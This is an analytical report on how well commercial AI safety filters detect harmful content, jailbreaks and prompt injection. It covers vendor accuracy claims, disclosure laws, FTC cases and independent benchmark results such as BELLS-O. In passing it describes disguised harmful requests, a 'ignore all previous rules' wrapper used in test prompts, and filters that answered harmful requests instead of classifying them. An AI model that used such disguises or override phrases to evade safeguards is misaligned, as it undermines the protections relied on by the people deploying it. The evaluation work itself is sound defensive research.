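AWS publishes "AI service cards" for some services, including Amazon Transcribe's tool for detecting toxic speech. The cards describe the intended uses, the design and AWS's approach to testing. AWS has also advertised that Bedrock Guardrails blocks up to 88% of harmful content, a claim that is hard to disprove because it says "up to". To use that figure, a buyer would need to know the test set, the threshold and how many harmless messages the filter blocked at that threshold.

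When OpenAI launched its current moderation model in 2024, it said the model did 42% better than the previous one on an internal test in 40 languages. Because the figure is relative and the test is private, a buyer can't tell how many harmful messages the model still misses in Swahili, for example. OpenAI disclosed more about an earlier filter in 2022, when its researchers published a paper with results for each category and released 1,680 labelled examples.

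Security firms tend to report a single high accuracy figure. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* states that vendors routinely claim to detect attacks with 95% to 98% accuracy or more, often on public datasets full of obvious attacks. Buyers who run their own trials may lack the expertise to write realistic attacks and ask the vendor how to test, so the vendor ends up designing the test. Mindgard sells security testing and so has an interest in the matter, but its account of how vendors get their numbers is plausible and fits Young's results.

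A vendor can also quote an outside benchmark whose test data its model may have seen in training. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports scores of 85% and 86% on GuardBench, which researchers at the European Commission built from 40 datasets. Only five of the datasets were new. If the other 35 were available to train on, independent scoring doesn't prevent contamination.

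Lakera's self-assessment in the Cloud Security Alliance registry contains no error rates, because vendors fill in the questionnaire only with yes, no or "not applicable" for each cloud-security control, with space for an explanation.

Mozilla.ai, a company owned by the Mozilla Foundation, has a better format for benchmark results. Its any-guardrail project gives developers a common interface for different filters and keeps a registry of their results. *Benchmarks & Model Cards* requires each result to include its source and allows a flag for contamination. Two scores count as comparable only if they come from the same dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold rule and test software.

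For commercial filters, parts of the format are left blank. The registry had no benchmark result for Lakera Guard in August 2026, and its page on the product, *Lakera Guard*, still had none on 23 November. The page does advertise the training data, which it describes as more than 80 million attack prompts from Gandalf, a public game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. Lakera has released only 279,000 of these prompts, so an auditor can't check whether a test set overlaps with the rest. Fomin's public collection includes prompts from the same game, so a good score for Lakera Guard on them would be weak evidence of its accuracy.

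### Do disclosure laws reach filters?

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* reproduces the text. The summary must cover twelve points, including the sources or owners of the datasets, when the developer collected the data and when it first used them. The law counts testing and validation as training, so the summary should cover test data too. An auditor of filters would find much of this useful.

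But the act applies only to generative AI, which it defines as AI that can produce synthetic content, such as text or images, resembling its training data. A classifier that returns a score of 0.6 for jailbreaking doesn't produce such content. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed an earlier draft that covered "AI systems or services" generally, which would have included classifiers.

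The answer is less clear for filters built on language models, such as Llama Guard, which write their verdicts as text. A vendor would argue that the word "unsafe" is hardly synthetic content. Young's results support the opposite argument by showing that these filters can generate other text, even if their makers don't want them to. Two of them sometimes answered harmful requests at length instead of classifying them, and Nvidia's did so in 13.6% of its responses.

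A filter that counts as generative may still be exempt if its sole purpose is to help ensure "security and integrity". California's privacy law defines that phrase to include detecting security incidents and resisting malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal actions. The definition fits a prompt-injection detector quite well but a hate-speech filter badly, since much hate speech is legal in the United States. The drafts that covered all AI systems already had this exemption, so even they would probably not have applied to the filters that security firms sell.

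Even if the act applied, it would give an auditor limited help. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, the act doesn't define the "high-level" detail it requires and provides no compliance mechanism. It also doesn't require disclosure of error rates.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Such a model must display "significant generality" and be able to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, so a filter that only sorts messages into harmful and harmless does not qualify. If a vendor makes a filter by retraining a general-purpose model, the original model's provider must publish a summary for that model. The vendor normally does not have to publish one for the attack prompts it added, unless it retrained the model so extensively that the vendor counts as the provider of a new general-purpose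 model.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to report on their automated content moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must break those indicators down by language. The requirement applies to the platform that uses a filter, not the vendor that sells it, and it doesn't cover a bank's chatbot. Still, it shows that legislators can require error rates for filters without requiring disclosure of the training data.

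### Penalties for unsupported accuracy claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising even if no disclosure law applies. Its closest case to one involving a guardrail product was against Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate.

According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model behind Workado's AI-text detector had been trained or fine-tuned only for academic writing, but customers used the detector on marketing copy. Independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance if half the texts were written by AI. A vendor that trains a filter on well-known jailbreaks and advertises it as protection against attackers in general would be making a similar mistake.

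The settlement bars Workado from making claims about how well its detector works unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, interprets the order as requiring Workado to repeat its tests each time it makes a claim. Workado did not admit wrongdoing.

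Two earlier FTC cases also involved detection. In November 2024 the agency acted against Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts, and DataGuidance reports that it forbade Evolv to misrepresent test results or how well the scanners avoid flagging harmless items (false positives). In December 2024 the FTC acted against IntelliVision for claiming, without adequate evidence, that its facial-recognition software was free of gender and racial bias and had one of the highest accuracy rates.

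The FTC has continued to bring cases over AI marketing claims under new leadership. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three between April 2025 and February 2026. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders worth $930,000 against three firms that had falsely claimed to offer an "active listening" service.

This remedy has serious limits for buyers of filters. None of these cases concerned a guardrail product. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says it is still unsettled what counts as competent evidence for AI accuracy, though the law firm expects it to include information about training and testing. A vendor can also avoid trouble by making vaguer claims. The FTC needs evidence that a claim is false, and in Workado's case that evidence came from independent testing, which a benchmark clause can prevent.

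### A minimum disclosure sheet

A vendor could fill in a short form for each version of its filter. Most of the entries below come from practices that developers or researchers already follow.

| Entry | What the vendor would state |
|---|---|
| Version | A dated name, what changed, and how long customers can keep using the old version |
| Training data | Every public dataset by name, a description of private sources, and collection dates for both |
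| Test sets | The name and revision of each dataset, who ran the test, and how much of it was in the training data |
| Definitions | How the labels in each test set match the filter's categories |
| Threshold | The setting used, and whether the vendor chose it before seeing the results |
| Errors | False positive and false negative rates, with the number of items, by language, type of traffic and group of people |
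| Unfamiliar data | Results on whole datasets that the vendor kept out of training |

For example, an entry might report that, at a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail wrongly flagged 12 of 30,000 harmless Spanish banking messages that were not in its training data. A buyer could check that claim and make an accurate sheet a condition of sale.

The rates of missed attacks and false alarms need to be reported separately because a combined score can hide which error a detector tends to make. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on unfamiliar kinds of text. One detector missed most attacks in computer code but rarely flagged harmless code, while another still caught attacks in code but raised many false alarms on legal text. When the researchers put an official-sounding instruction in front of harmless messages, a third detector flagged 92% of them.

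The threshold matters because a vendor can adjust it until the results look good. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a stricter method in which testers fix one threshold at a low false positive rate, remove duplicates across datasets, and then test on datasets that weren't used to train the detector. The *Baszta* developers' audit is a good model for the overlap entry because they published the overlap count, though it reflected badly on them, and dropped the affected results.

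A dishonest vendor could still put false figures on the sheet. But a regulator or customer could later disprove a specific claim like "none of these 30,000 messages were in our training data" much more easily than a vague one like "industry-leading accuracy".

### Trade secrets and help to attackers

Vendors would probably object first that their training data is a trade secret. Elon Musk's xAI made this argument when it sued over AB 2013 in December 2025, calling the act a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the act. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the judge as accepting that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets, but xAI had described its own too generally to show that they were. An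 appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI have published their summaries.

The objection has some merit for a filter, because an unusual source of attacks may be the vendor's main advantage over its rivals. But a vendor can fill in the sheet by describing its private data without releasing it. Lakera already advertises where its prompts come from, and a competitor can't recreate 80 million prompts from that description. Naming the public datasets reveals even less. A vendor might reasonably withhold the proportions in which it mixes its data, since an auditor doesn't need them to check for overlap.

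The overlap check is harder to arrange because the vendor could train on the auditor's test set if she shared it, and would have to reveal its confidential training data for her to run the check herself. They could both give their data to a third party that reports only the number of matches, though paraphrases would still be hard to count.

Vendors could also object that a list of weak spots helps attackers. Fomin judges this risk small because attackers already get past filters and can find weaknesses by trial and error. Fomin doesn't measure the risk, but the argument is a good one for error rates. If a filter catches 95% of attacks in English and 40% in Swahili, an attacker can discover the gap in an afternoon, while a bank in Nairobi with no security researchers may not discover it until after an attack.

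The sheet needs to list only the rates, not the attacks that got through. A vendor that has just found a severe weakness could fairly delay publishing the one affected rate while it works on a fix, as long as it warns the customers who depend on the filter.

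## What have academic audits of commercial filters found?

Researchers who don't sell filters have published only a few audits that name commercial products. The largest found that five hate-speech filters missed much of the hate speech that contained no slurs, and wrongly flagged many harmless sentences about gay, Jewish, Muslim and Black people. In 2026, a French benchmark found that three hosted filters did worse on plainly harmful requests than the best downloadable filters. Neither study covers Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails or Google's Model Armor.

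### The audit of five moderation services

Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Jigsaw's Perspective. They measured error rates, then swapped the names of groups within sentences, and finally looked for the words that caused the mistakes.

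The texts came from four public English-language datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long reader comments, and HateXplain contains short posts, many with slurs. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which belittles a group through stereotypes, jokes or hints. ToxiGen is partly machine-written.

Because the services score different categories, the researchers picked the ones from each service that best fitted a dataset's definition of hate and used the highest of those scores. When they analysed individual words, they counted any score above 0.5 as hate. The paper doesn't list the thresholds behind each service's error rates, so a reader can't tell how much a customer could have lowered those rates by choosing a better threshold.

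Each cell below gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 3% / 56% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

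The ToxiGen error rates given here for OpenAI have been corrected. The audit paper prints 5.6% and 33.2%, which would mean an accuracy of 80.6% on a balanced dataset, but the same row gives 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), the pilot for the audit, prints 33.2% and 56.0%, which doesn't match that accuracy either. Rates of 3.3% and 56.0% do match it, so a decimal point was probably misplaced.

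On ToxiGen, four of the five services missed more than half of the hateful texts. Google's service missed the fewest, but only by flagging 39% of the harmless ones. The main problem on HateXplain was overflagging, with every service flagging at least 40% of the harmless posts.

Amazon's filter had error rates of 8% on Civil Comments but a miss rate of 52% on ToxiGen. In the pilot, Hartmann and colleagues suspected that Amazon had trained the filter on the Civil Comments data. Jigsaw's Perspective also did well on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had published.

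### Which groups the filters handled worst

To compare groups, the researchers used a version of AUC, the measure that covers all thresholds at once. For each group they built a test set in which half of the texts concerned that group and half came from the dataset as a whole. A filter that guessed at random would score 50%. These are the results on ToxiGen:

| Texts about | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
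|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 80% | 75% | 65% | 86% | 85% |
| Black people | 68% | 66% | 66% | 87% | 75% |
| Disabled people | 80% | 41% | 68% | 93% | 82% |
| Women | 86% | 76% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| Jewish people | 77% | 49% | 64% | 86% | 81% |
| Latino people | 71% | 73% | 57% | 86% | 72% |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 69% | 57% | 49% | 86% | 73% |
| Muslims | 75% | 50% | 61% | 85% | 86% |

OpenAI's filter performed the most evenly across groups. Microsoft's could not distinguish hateful texts about LGBTQIA+ people from harmless ones, and Google's was no better than chance for three groups. Small differences in performance mean little because some groups had only a few hundred texts.

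Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 harmless texts. The choice of categories may partly explain this. Google's filter scores text for topics such as religion and health as well as for insults, and a harmless sentence about Judaism or disability would score high on those topics. Hartmann and colleagues report that the false positive rate stayed high when they tried other combinations of categories, though in the pilot they said they could not entirely rule out an error of their own.

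### Does the name of a group raise the score?

Error rates can't show whether a filter is biased against a group, because texts about one group may be harder to judge than those about another. The researchers therefore changed only the word for the group in a sentence and compared the scores. For example, "Being gay is great" should score the same as "Being straight is great". They used 34 such pairs of words in 25,738 pairs of short artificial sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain.

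For most minority groups, sentences got higher hate scores than the same sentences about the majority group, though the difference was often small. The word "gay" had the largest effect, raising the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, that increase would get a harmless sentence blocked if it otherwise scored 0.3. Amazon's filter reacted most strongly to words for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's reacted least overall. Sentences about Latino people mostly scored lower than the same sentences about white people, which fits the finding that filters often miss hate against Latino people.

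Google's scores changed little when the researchers changed a sentence about Muslims to one about Christians, and they found this hard to reconcile with Google's error rates. The topic scores would explain it, since both sentences are about religion.

The artificial sentences give cleaner evidence than the real posts, because swapping words in a real post can change its meaning or produce nonsense, such as a complaint that the Christian world is ripping off the Christians. There were too few sentences about disability to draw any conclusion.

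In the third experiment, the researchers hid words in misclassified texts to find out which had raised or lowered the score. Words such as "gay" and "jews" often contributed to harmless texts being flagged as hate. For Google, 26 of the 50 most influential groups of words were names for minorities. Cheerful words such as "lucky" and "brave" helped hateful texts get through. This is weaker evidence than the swaps, because almost every text in ToxiGen is about a minority and the researchers analysed only the errors. But the results are consistent across the experiments, and together they suggest that both kinds of mistake happen because the filters treat the name of a group as a sign of hate, and so flag harmless texts that contain one and miss hateful texts that don't.

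### Counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and disputed labels

Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by type. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% (Perspective) to 27% (Microsoft) of the false positives. Another 6% to 9% were counter-speech, in which someone criticises a hateful remark, often by quoting it. Slurs that members of a group had reclaimed made up 10% of OpenAI's false positives but none of Google's or Perspective's. Among the false negatives, 19% to 28% were implicit hate, and 8% to 15% referred to the group by a name the filter apparently didn't recognise.

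These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a filter flags counter-speech. If 9% of a filter's false positives are counter-speech, it may be blocking nearly all the counter-speech it receives or very little of it. Measuring that rate would require a test set of counter-speech, which none of the four datasets provides.

The readers also disagreed with some of the datasets' labels. They judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful, and 7% to 12% of each service's supposed misses to be harmless. They were unsure about many others. The true error rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than the published ones.

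*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025), an academic study of moderation classifiers, also raises concerns about fairness to minorities and inconsistent treatment of similar texts.

### What has replaced the five services

A company that buys a filter today would mostly get a different product from the ones audited. OpenAI's current moderation model dates from September 2024, a month after the audit ended. Microsoft has replaced Content Moderator with Content Safety, and Perspective closes at the end of 2026. Amazon and Google now sell Bedrock Guardrails and Model Armor for use with chatbots, and results for their older text services are weak evidence of how well either works.

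Nobody seems to have repeated the swap experiment on the replacements. Doing so would take fairly little work, since the short sentences and the list of 34 pairs already exist.

### BELLS, a French benchmark

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris, has tested filters meant to protect AI models. This work began with *BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a collection of tests for such filters, including some for kinds of failure new to the filters.

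The first large comparison came a year later. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested five filters on 990 plain requests and more than 5,000 disguised ones, such as requests in code or set within a story. Only one of the filters, Lakera Guard, was closed. For comparison, they simply asked general-purpose language models whether each request was harmful.

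| System | Plain harmful requests caught | Disguised ones caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general model) | 87% | 87% | 1.5% |
| NeMo (Nvidia) | 86% | 80% | 19% |
| Lakera Guard | 67% | 78% | 10% |
| LangKit (WhyLabs) | 24% | 55% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 5% | 55% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard (Protect AI) | 0.2% | 80% | 0.0% |

(The paper's own summary table has the headings of the two detection columns the other way round. Its breakdown by type of harm shows that this must be a mistake, because LLM Guard caught almost none of the plain requests there.)

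The results don't quite support Mariaccia and colleagues' conclusion that general ability matters more than special training. Prompt Guard is built to detect attacks on a model's instructions, and a plain request for a bomb recipe isn't such an attack. Its 5% score shows that it does a narrower job than the one the benchmark tested, and a buyer who wanted to detect both attacks and harmful requests would need a second filter.

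### BELLS-O

CeSIA's next benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), compared 19 dedicated filters with 14 general models, and tested most of the dedicated filters only on the task they were built for. Unlike in its previous benchmark, the best dedicated filters matched the best general models at spotting plainly harmful content. Dedicated filters were also typically about five times faster. None of the researchers works for a filter vendor, and the UK's AI Security Institute gave them a grant.

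The main test has 1,100 harmful requests, 100 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and 300 harmless ones. Another test pairs most of these requests with replies. Only three of the 19 dedicated filters were closed products, and they are the first three in this table:

| System | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
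| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% | 93.9% | 14.0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% |
| Microsoft Content Safety | 52.9% | 1.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (downloadable) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (downloadable) | 93.1% | 0.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (downloadable) | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma-2B (downloadable) | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |
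| GPT-5.2 (general model) | 89.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 0.0% |

Microsoft's 52.9% mostly reflects which kinds of harm its filter covers. The filter caught 90% or more of the hate speech, sexual content and self-harm requests and 74% of those about physical harm, but only 13% of those about invading someone's privacy and 7% of those about hacking. Kang and colleagues' test on policy documents showed the same pattern. OpenAI's filter also had gaps, catching 95% of requests about physical harm but 38% of those about scams and manipulation.

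Lakera's false positives are harder to excuse because its default policy flagged about 61 of 300 everyday requests that the researchers had chosen for being clearly harmless. Customers can change the policy, and turning off some detectors would presumably reduce false positives, but the benchmark tested only the default.

In Young's test, Qwen3Guard did far worse on new prompts than on public ones, perhaps because it had memorised the public ones or because the new ones hid their purpose. For BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues wrote 300 harmful requests that state their purpose plainly. Qwen3Guard caught 91% of these, compared with 98% of the requests from public datasets. Disguise is therefore the likelier explanation for most of the drop in Young's test, though Waibl and colleagues used the filter's strict mode, which counts "controversial" content as harmful.

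### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful jailbreak prompts but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts were innocent questions in unusual forms, such as written in code or wrapped in a command to ignore all previous rules. The benchmark labels them harmless because answering them would hurt nobody. Lakera could fairly reply that its customers want to block anyone who sends such a command, whatever the question. All five dedicated detectors flagged more than a quarter of these prompts, so the disagreement over definitions affects the whole class of product. The general models were prompted to judge only harm and did much better by that standard. GPT-5.2, for example, caught 90.5% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 15.9% of the harmless ones.

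Dedicated detectors clearly outperformed general models on prompt injection. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of the attacks and flagged 14.4% of the harmless texts. PIGuard, which is free to download, caught 92.1% and flagged only 0.3%. No general model caught more than 69.2%, but they were again asked about harm, and many of the injections contained no harmful request. Most of the detectors' lead came from one of the two datasets, so the ranking could differ on another test set.

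In many other papers, researchers look for ways to defeat filters and usually find some, but a successful attack doesn't show how often a filter fails against ordinary attackers.

### How the test set and the date changed the scores

In the first run of BELLS-O, a small model from the French company Mistral had the highest score by a wide margin, catching about 97% of harmful requests. That looked suspicious because another Mistral model had written some of the requests. When the researchers had an unrelated model reword the machine-written requests, the score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was also being tested, had helped select the machine-written requests. It caught 77% of those but only 58% of the others, and the researchers can't rule out that its selection favored requests it was better at catching. An auditor who uses AI to write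 test items should therefore check whether any filter in the comparison is built on the same model.

Audit results can go out of date within months. Between two runs about six months apart, Lakera Guard's catch rate on harmful replies rose by 7.8 percentage points, and its false positive rate on requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%. Waibl and colleagues think a vendor update most likely caused the changes. The results for OpenAI's filter barely changed between the runs.

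BELLS-O is almost entirely in English and leaves out borderline requests, long conversations and agents' actions. A bank's customers will send plenty of borderline messages, and the researchers expect higher false positive rates on those. BELLS-O's harmless requests are everyday questions on many subjects, so they can't show whether the newer filters from OpenAI and Microsoft still flag innocent sentences about gay people or Muslims.

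### Why researchers mostly study filters they can download

The literature on downloadable filters is much larger. GuardBench, a 40-dataset benchmark from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. But Mariaccia and colleagues point out that it was mainly used to test versions of IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard, along with a few similar models. Buyers can therefore find independent Spanish-language results for some filters they could run themselves, but probably not for those sold by their cloud providers.

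Researchers can also run tests on downloadable filters that would be slow or awkward to run on hosted ones. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three downloadable filters on hundreds of thousands of sentences from the web, including 257,210 that had passed four simpler filters of the kind developers use to clean training data. The three guardrails each labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 of those 257,210 sentences (1.5% to 4.2%) as unsafe.

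The filters also flagged different kinds of content. About two thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy. Three quarters of MD-Judge's, a filter from an academic project, concerned toxic language or the way a group was portrayed. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard most often flagged non-violent crime and politically sensitive topics. Replacing one of these filters with another would change what gets blocked as well as how much.

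The study found signs of the bias that Hartmann and colleagues had found in commercial services. Among sentences that at least one of the simpler filters had flagged, Llama Guard flagged 38% of those that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The other two guardrails showed similar gaps. But the study compared different sentences instead of swapping words within the same one, so pornographic pages that mention transgender people could account for some of the gap.

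Two students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91% of those that a guardrail had flagged. This is not a false positive rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students were also deciding whether to remove a text from a collection, not whether a chatbot should answer it.

None of this required a vendor's permission. In BELLS-O, one pass of all 1,400 requests through Qwen3Guard cost less than a cent on a rented computer, and the researchers ran it five times. Quota limits allowed them only one pass through Microsoft's Content Safety and kept them from reporting results for replies. They couldn't get access to two other commercial guardrails. They add that some free allowances are too small for even one run, which also makes it hard for others to repeat the test.

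Access also helps explain which closed products appear in these studies. Lakera Guard and OpenAI's moderation service were free to the BELLS-O team. Perspective was also free, and researchers have used it extensively to study online toxicity. A filter that a company sells only through a sales team may protect far more chatbots than any of these and still have no error rate published by anyone outside the company.

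## How far can tests by vendors, testing firms and certifiers be trusted?

Academic audits cover few commercial filters, so buyers often have only tests by companies that stand to gain from the result. These tests can reveal a serious weakness, but the published ones are too small or too easily skewed to rank the leading products. A certificate is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a product can earn one without anyone publishing its error rates.

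### A vendor tests its own product

*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares DKnownAI Guard with Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's Content Safety and Lakera Guard. The researchers work for the company in Beijing that sells DKnownAI Guard, which came first on both measures. The paper is one of the few published tests of Amazon's current filter.

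The team drew 1,018 items at random from eight public datasets of attacks and harmful requests. The datasets labelled every item harmful, but the team reread each one and judged 166 to be harmless. It then sent the items to all four filters.

| Filter | Harmful items caught (of 852) | Harmless items flagged (of 166) |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 16 (9.6%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 21 (12.7%) |
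| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 17 (10.2%) |
| Microsoft Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 24 (14.5%) |

On harmless items, DKnownAI Guard beat Amazon's filter by one item, and even the gap between first and last could easily be chance. Its ten-item lead over Lakera on harmful items could also be chance, unless the two filters missed mostly the same items, which readers can't check because the paper gives no item-by-item results. Its lead over Amazon and Microsoft on harmful items can't be chance, but it might be a result of the team's own choices.

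The labels are the biggest concern. The people who decided which items were harmless work for the company that decided what DKnownAI Guard should block. Even if they were honest, they could tend to agree with their own product on borderline cases. The paper doesn't report how many people read each item or how often they disagreed. Changing one label could have erased DKnownAI Guard's lead over Amazon on harmless items, and changing two could have reversed it.

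The team also chose the datasets and emphasized attacks against agents, which the company designed its filter to stop. One dataset, CSSBench, contains attacks specific to the Chinese language, which may suit a filter made in Beijing. The paper doesn't give the number of items from each dataset or separate scores for them, so readers can't tell how much the choice of datasets affected the results. All eight datasets are public, and the team reports no check for overlap with DKnownAI Guard's training data. Although the paper is about agents, the test used only text, and no agent took any action.

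Li and colleagues had to pick settings for their rivals as well. They counted any Microsoft severity score above zero as a block, which is the strictest choice and raises false alarms. They counted a Lakera detection only at the two highest confidence levels, which lowers both its catch rate and its false alarms. They don't give the strength setting for Amazon's filter or the version of any product. The settings may explain why Lakera Guard flagged 20% of plainly harmless requests in BELLS-O but only 13% of the harmless items in this test, which were supposed to be much harder to classify.

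Li and colleagues explain the false alarms inconsistently. They first attribute them to the difficulty of the items, not to any fault in the filters, but in the conclusion they attribute Microsoft's false alarms to "a common deficiency in current security guardrails". The first explanation is better, because all the harmless items came from collections of harmful text. For the same reason, a false positive rate near 10% on these items is little guide to how often a filter would wrongly flag messages from a bank's ordinary customers.

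Li and colleagues, to their credit, published their counts and blocking rules, and readers couldn't find most of these problems without them. But they did not publish the 1,018 items with their new labels, so nobody else can repeat the test, and the paper appears not to meet AWS's replication rule.

### A reseller's test

TrueFoundry sells a gateway through which companies can use filters from several vendors. In *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers*, Kumar (2026) describes TrueFoundry's tests of filters on three tasks, with 400 items for each. Only the content-moderation test compared rivals, because TrueFoundry tested only Microsoft's filter on personal data and only Pangea's on prompt injection. Kumar concludes that no provider wins at every task, but the tests can't show that when two of the three tasks had no competing filters.

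The content-moderation test had 162 harmful items and 238 harmless ones. Kumar reports the share of alarms that were right and the share of harmful items caught, and the number of errors follows from those figures:

| Filter | Harmful items caught (of 162) | Harmless items flagged (of 238) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 142 (88%) | 12 (5%) |
| Microsoft Content Safety | 117 (72%) | 30 (13%) |
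| Promptfoo | 92 (57%) | 57 (24%) |

Kumar gives a margin of error of 3 to 5 percentage points, but that applies to accuracy, which uses all 400 items. The catch rate depends only on the 162 harmful ones. For OpenAI's filter, the 95% interval is

88% ± 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 162) = 88% ± 5 percentage points.

Microsoft's filter caught 72% of the items, ± 7 points. OpenAI's caught 15 points more, and the margin on that gap is about 9 points, so OpenAI's filter really did do better on this kind of item. It also did better in BELLS-O, though both filters had lower catch rates there. Results for a single type of harm would be much less certain. For example, the set has 25 violent items, so a filter that caught 80% of them would have a margin of 16 points.

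This comparison therefore has a more serious weakness than its sample size. TrueFoundry compiled the items by hand instead of using public benchmarks, which makes contamination less likely but means readers must rely on its judgement. It also gave each provider a separate answer key, because vendors define harm differently. That is fair if the key follows the vendor's published categories, but it lets a tester excuse an error by changing the key. The scores of all three filters fit the same totals of harmful and harmless items, so the separate keys may have made little difference.

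Pangea's prompt-injection detector caught 198 of 200 attacks but also flagged 66 of 200 harmless questions. Kumar writes that it flags legitimate questions "occasionally", which is a generous description of one in three, even though the questions were deliberately difficult (for example, about how guardrails work). A company that offers Pangea's filter through its own gateway has little reason to emphasize these errors.

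### Commercial testing firms

NSS Labs, the testing firm that CrowdStrike sued in 2017, has announced a programme for testing guardrails. It began with a white paper in March 2026 that recommends testing three areas: threat detection in inputs, controls on data leaving in outputs, and safeguards for agents. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported the paper. All three sell guardrails. Their engineers can help a tester avoid configuration mistakes, but they can also shape a framework to favour what their products do well.

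NSS Labs (2026) released a full test method in April. It expands the three areas to eight, adding areas such as speed, logging and behaviour under heavy load, and uses hundreds of thousands of attack variations. NSS Labs doesn't show vendors all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder for them to tune a product to the test.

NSS Labs tests each product only on the features its vendor publicly documents, and it doesn't plan to name a single winner. Limiting the tests this way avoids results like the zero Microsoft's Content Safety scored on financial violations, which it was never designed to catch. But a vendor can avoid a bad score by documenting fewer features, so buyers have to compare which features NSS Labs tested as well as the results.

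NSS Labs had announced no results for a guardrail product by 9 June 2026, but that day it published a result for a Zscaler network-security service, which suggests what a guardrail result might look like. NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) names the product and its exact version, states that the tester used recommended or default settings, and offers the full report free. It also reports that 15 of 4,098 legitimate items were wrongly blocked, so a reader can calculate a 95% interval for the false positive rate (0.2% to 0.6%), which most guardrail vendors don't make possible.

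The announcements don't explain who pays for the guardrail tests or whether a vendor can withdraw after a bad result. A group test is better evidence than a report on one product if the firm publishes every score. NSS Labs (2017) reported scores from 57.9% to 100% for 13 products in the test that CrowdStrike tried to block. If the guardrail programme covers only vendors that volunteer, those with the weakest filters may not take part.

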